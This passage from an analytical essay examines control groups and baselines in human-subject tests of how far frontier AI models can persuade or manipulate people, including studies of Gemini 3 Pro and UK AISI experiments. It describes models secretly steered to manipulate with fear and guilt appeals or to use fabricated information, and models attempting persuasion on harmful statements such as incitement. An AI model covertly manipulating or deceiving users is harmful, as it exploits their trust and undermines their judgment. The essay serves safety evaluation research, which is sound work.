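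The averages might also hide influence in opposite directions. The AI affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. If it led a generous person to give £5 more and a reluctant one to give £5 less, the average would stay the same. Comparison with the group that received no advice can't detect such shifts, because its members never stated an initial preference. To look for them without breaking their promise, the researchers could have asked that group for a first answer too, or had the AI argue for a randomly chosen amount and told participants it was doing so.

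## Whether persuasion tests of frontier models should add these baselines

Companies and governments already test how well frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, can change people's minds. The large tests with human participants have control groups, but what those groups do varies between tests, which affects how persuasive the AI appears. Adding groups that see only a recommendation, or the AI's arguments as plain text, would help show why people changed their minds. It would also make the tests larger, and some decisions about a model don't depend on knowing why.

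### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants judged a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, and some chose between two health supplements. They marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

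About a third of participants talked to a model secretly instructed to promote one side and to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt (explicit steering). Another third talked to a model that also had a secret goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone (non-explicit steering). The rest had no contact with the AI and instead turned over cards on the screen, which were also one-sided. In finance, for example, three cards praised the promoted fund and three criticised the other.

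Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the promoted side. They counted it as strengthened if someone who started neutral or already on that side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
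|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed significantly more beliefs than the cards did. On health, the explicitly steered AI flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but the other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

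Telling the model to manipulate greatly changed what it wrote but often had little effect on the outcome. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% otherwise, yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many beliefs they changed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, but the model may have used them when people resisted, so this doesn't show that they backfire.

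The effects on behaviour were smaller. After talking to the AI about a policy, 39% to 40% of people agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who saw cards. Donations to a campaign group did not differ significantly. In finance, 60% to 62% of people who talked to the AI staked a small bonus on their investment plan, compared with 52% of those who saw cards. They could stake it on whichever plan they had chosen, so the conversation may have made people more confident rather than more obedient. In health, neither measure of behaviour changed significantly.

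The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, and participants had to stay in the browser window so they couldn't look them up. Afterwards they watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on what had been false. This is a more thorough debriefing than a paragraph on the final screen. But the policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, were real, and a quiz can't restore the opinion someone held beforehand.

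### A strong control can make an AI look weak

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. With explicit steering in health, 271 people flipped and 221 did not, so the odds of flipping were 271/221 = 1.226. With the cards, 234 flipped and 271 did not, so the odds were 234/271 = 0.863. The odds ratio is therefore 1.226/0.863 = 1.42. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards.

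By this measure the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. One possible reason is that safety training made the model stiff on medical subjects, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. But Akbulut and colleagues also note that the health cards were unusually effective, which would lower the odds ratio whatever the AI did. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, the policy cards as summaries of search results, and the finance cards as analysts' views. Participants may have found the reviews more convincing.

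This effect is larger than it may seem. The explicitly steered AI flipped a larger share of beliefs in health (55%) than in policy (49%), but its odds ratio against the cards was lower in health (1.4) than in policy (2.1). If the health cards had flipped as few beliefs as the policy cards, the health ratio would have been about 2.7. For strengthened beliefs, the finance odds ratio of 4.8 is the highest in the study, but it would have been about 1.1 if the finance cards had strengthened beliefs as often as the policy cards.

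These recalculations don't prove that the cards were responsible. Investors may be reluctant to put nearly all their money in one fund, in which case few would strengthen their belief whatever was on the cards, and the AI's 49% would be impressive. People may also change their minds easily about supplements they had never heard of. A group that answered twice without seeing the cards or the AI would have helped separate these explanations. If 15% of this group had strengthened their belief when asked about finance, for instance, the finance cards would have had almost no effect.

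Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, but they pooled people who saw cards with people who talked to the AI in these tests. Indian participants may therefore have responded differently to information in general, rather than to AI in particular. Comparing the AI's advantage over the cards between countries would test more directly whether the AI's influence differs.

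### The UK AI Security Institute's experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study involving the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much 19 language models could change political opinions. The 76,977 British adults in the study either discussed one of 707 political issues with one of the models or joined a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and measured its effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards, on a 100-point scale.

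AISI's own summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, ranks training and instructions above model size as causes of persuasiveness. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point, whereas telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The same methods tended to make the models less accurate.

Some participants read a 200-word message from an AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had about 71% and 66% of the effect of a conversation. For GPT-4.5, conversation had an effect of about 10.5 points compared with the control group but only 3.6 compared with the message.

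The message is only close to a plain-text baseline, because conversations lasted nine minutes on average and could include many more arguments than fit in 200 words. The extra 3.6 points may therefore come from the additional material, the exchange, or both. Giving people a transcript of someone else's conversation would keep the amount of material the same.

The experiments also give some evidence on whether people respond to an AI's reasons. Models were more persuasive in conditions where they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which on this estimate account for only 1.7 points of the 9.4-point effect. By the same estimate, a conversation without factual claims would still have an effect of nearly 8 points. This is a rough guess, because no condition tested such a conversation and because a model can give moral arguments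 or tell stories without making factual claims. Testing a bare recommendation would have shown how much influence the models had when they gave no reasons.

In another condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and the model's persuasiveness did not change significantly. The increase was too small to test whether people notice or care when an AI's facts are false.

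### Controls in other political experiments

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with the campaign advertisements that people already see. Its two experiments tested seven models with 19,145 Americans. The control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. In the immigration part of the first experiment, conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported a policy on college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

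This comparison is useful because a campaign has to choose between these methods. It is less useful for judging whether a machine argues better than a person, since the median chatbot wrote over 600 words and answered objections, while the advocate had a minute at most. The experimenters also meant to show a human advertisement about the minimum wage, but a technical fault produced a blank page, so they adjusted an estimate from an earlier study, which gave 5.9 points for the human advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. That is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

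Experiments on models that aren't instructed to persuade use different controls. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 250 people answered neutral political questions in writing while 750 talked to a model about politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design with ordinary, deliberately slanted and neutral chatbots, plus a control group. The researchers planned to check that the neutral chatbot had the same effect as the control. This check is worth copying because, if a neutral conversation changes opinions, experimenters can't attribute the whole effect of a slanted chatbot to its slant.

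### What developers' policies compare

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the abilities that would require extra safeguards. One is the ability to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory. A footnote defines additional harm as harm relative to "a baseline without generative AI".

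This rules out an off-topic chat with a language model as the main comparison, since the chat is itself generative AI. But it leaves open what should replace the AI, which could be nothing, a balanced article, a one-sided leaflet or a skilled human propagandist. The cards in the Gemini 3 Pro study are closest to the leaflet. They are a reasonable choice if the worry is that a manipulator will replace leaflets with chatbots. If people would otherwise have read balanced information, the cards are too strong a baseline and the test understates what the AI adds.

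Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes manipulation among the four areas of severe risk. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring both how often a model tries to manipulate and how well it succeeds helps to build more targeted safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses, alongside help with weapons and cyberattacks.

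*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and a 2024 study by Anthropic had one group of people supply the prompts and another judge how persuasive the results were. This costs less than arranging live conversations, but the arguments are not tailored to the people judging them. In two more OpenAI tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. Adding a human advisor or silent control would not make these tests measure human deference, because the target of the persuasion is a model.

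### Tests of attempts on simulated users

Kowal and colleagues instead measured whether a model is willing to try to persuade. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, a language model plays a user who strongly doubts a statement. The model under test is instructed to persuade the user, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to incitement to violence.

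The method can cover topics on which it would be unethical to try to persuade real people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a 2026 update by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on nearly all of them. Gemini's rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, and to about 25% when they set the model to reason for longer.

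These figures describe how the model behaves, not how much it influences people. A simulated user is another model imitating a person's trust in AI, wish to be polite and attachment to their own opinions. If it gives way to a bare recommendation, the experimenter has learned something about that imitation. For this reason, Kowal and colleagues leave belief change out of their main measure.

Simulated users may not elicit the same behavior from a model as real ones. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants, and the share of replies with manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. They attribute the rise to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Some of the rise may also have occurred because the researchers were free to give the model more aggressive instructions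 when no real person would read the results.

### The case for adding baselines

The health cards show why common baselines would be valuable. A developer could unintentionally make a model look safer by comparing it with a more convincing leaflet. If every test included a group that answered twice without advice, readers could tell a weak AI from a strong control. Akbulut and colleagues are making their materials public, so other developers could use the same cards.

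Extra baselines would also help identify what the model itself contributes. In the trolley experiments by Krügel and colleagues, bare recommendations were at least as influential as recommendations with arguments. If the same were true in a persuasion test, the result would mostly reflect people's trust in the advisor, and a developer would do little to reduce the model's influence by training it to argue less skilfully.

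Restricting the most capable models would not prevent influence that needs no skill. If people change their choices a lot when a screen says "The assistant recommends A", then an old model, or a short program with a convincing name, could influence them too. Safety policies like Google's focus on dangerous abilities, on the assumption that a less able model is less dangerous, but the UK experiments already suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to its influence. Extra training raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

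Bare recommendations would show that people deferred, but not that their views moved too far, because a contested policy question often has no right answer to compare those views with.

### The case against

A person who loses their savings by following an AI's advice is harmed just as much if they trusted the AI as if its arguments persuaded them. A decision about releasing a model should depend on the model's total effect and on what would have happened without it. Subtracting the effect of a bare recommendation would remove some of the influence that people are worried about. A company could even use the subtraction to present a harmful product as harmless, by arguing that users would have followed anything labelled AI.

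This objection is correct about the headline figure, but it isn't a reason to avoid collecting the other figures, because the danger is in reporting only the difference.

Cost is a more practical difficulty. Five groups of 1,000 people in each of Google DeepMind's nine combinations of subject and country would require 45,000 participants, over four times as many as the actual study. Smaller groups would cost less but widen the error bars. Kowal and colleagues point out that these were already very wide in Google's earlier comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The estimated odds of belief change were roughly twice as high with the newer model, but the test couldn't establish that it was more persuasive.

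Developers also release models so quickly that if a design took a year to carry out, the results would always be about an old model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October, seven months after Google DeepMind announced its study of Gemini 3 Pro.

Testing several models together requires fewer participants. Testing four models separately, with five groups each, takes 20 groups. Tested together, the models can share one group that gets no advice, one that has an off-topic chat and one that sees a bare recommendation, since "The assistant recommends A" reads the same whichever model is behind it. Each model then needs only two groups of its own, one that talks with it and one that reads its arguments as text, which makes 11 groups in total. Hackenburg et al. and Chen et al. already compare several models with a shared control.

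Another objection is that the baselines are artificial, since a chatbot that gives no reasons may seem broken, but the conversations in existing tests are artificial too. AISI notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. A chatbot that gives no reasons is less of a departure from ordinary life than a nine-minute debate about an assigned policy.

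Bare recommendations needn't add much deception either. Existing tests already conceal the model's goal, and a model instructed to promote option A really does recommend it. The usual debriefing rules still apply.

### An invented test with five groups

Suppose an experimenter assigns 1,000 people to each of five groups and picks a side at random for each person. Everyone rates their opinion twice on a 100-point scale. The table gives each group's average movement towards the chosen side. Within each group, individual movements have a standard deviation of 25 points.

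| Group | Average movement |
|---|---|
| No advice | 1 |
| Off-topic chat with the AI | 2 |
| Bare recommendation from the AI | 5 |
| The AI's recommendation and arguments as text | 6 |
| Full conversation with the AI | 12 |

For a difference between any two groups, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 25 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

This gives the following results.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | What the groups differ in |
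|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation − no advice | 11 | 8.8 to 13.2 | Everything about the AI |
| Full conversation − off-topic chat | 10 | 7.8 to 12.2 | The recommendation, the arguments and discussing them |
| Full conversation − bare recommendation | 7 | 4.8 to 9.2 | The arguments and the conversation |
| Full conversation − text | 6 | 3.8 to 8.2 | The conversation, including any new arguments in it |
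| Bare recommendation − off-topic chat | 3 | 0.8 to 5.2 | A recommendation in place of an unrelated conversation |
| Text − bare recommendation | 1 | −1.2 to 3.2 | The arguments, without a conversation |
| Off-topic chat − no advice | 1 | −1.2 to 3.2 | Contact with the AI |

The full conversation clearly has the largest effect. But the experimenter can't tell whether the written arguments added anything to the bare recommendation, because the interval for the difference includes zero. It also includes 3 points, so the arguments might have increased the recommendation's effect considerably. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 9,800 people per group.

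With five groups, testing all ten possible pairs raises the risk of a false positive. A simple correction for ten tests widens the margin to about 3.1 points, so the 3-point difference between the bare recommendation and the off-topic chat would no longer be significant. The experimenter should therefore choose the few comparisons that matter before seeing the data.

It is tempting to divide the 11-point total among its causes. Compared with no advice, an off-topic chat adds 1 point and written arguments add 5. If conversation and arguments worked independently, having both would add 6 points. The full conversation actually adds 11, so 5 points appear only when people can discuss the arguments:

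(12 − 6) − (2 − 1) = 5

People may find an argument more convincing after the AI has answered their objection to it, but in an off-topic chat the AI has no objection to answer. This figure involves four averages, so its margin is about 3.1 points and the interval runs from 1.9 to 8.1.

As a result, no cause has a single correct share. Conversation accounts for 1 of the 11 points on its own and 6 when added to the arguments. The arguments account for 5 points on their own and 10 when added to conversation. From the same data, a developer that wanted to play down its model's reasoning could quote 5, and a critic could quote 10. Reports of such a test should give all the group averages so readers can see which calculation produced a claim.

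Reasons and conversation can also change how much people rely on trust, so deference doesn't necessarily account for 3 of the 12 points just because the bare recommendation had a 3-point effect.

### Choosing groups for a decision

A developer rarely needs all five groups for one decision.

| Decision | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether releasing a model would add to harm | Full conversation against the method a manipulator would otherwise use, and against no advice |
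| Whether a new version is more persuasive than the last | Both versions in the same experiment, with the same instructions |
| Whether to limit long conversations on sensitive subjects | Full conversation against the same material as text |
| Whether to check the model's facts more strictly | Accurate and inaccurate arguments, each against a bare recommendation |
| Whether to warn users not to rely on the AI's word | Bare recommendations with and without the warning, against no advice |
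| Whether restricting only the most capable models would help | Full conversations with strong and weak models, against a bare recommendation |

The most useful addition to routine pre-release tests is a group that answers twice without advice. It needs no AI or deception, and the same group can be the baseline for every model tested at the same time. In the Gemini 3 Pro study, such a group would have shown how much of the gap between health and finance came from the cards.

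The bare recommendation should be the next baseline added, but not necessarily for every release. Its effect depends mainly on how much people trust AI, which one developer's new model is unlikely to change quickly. A shared study, perhaps run once a year in several countries, could track the effect for the whole industry. If the effect grew while the models' arguments became no more persuasive, developers would have reason to work on how their products present advice, even if each new model passed its own persuasion test.
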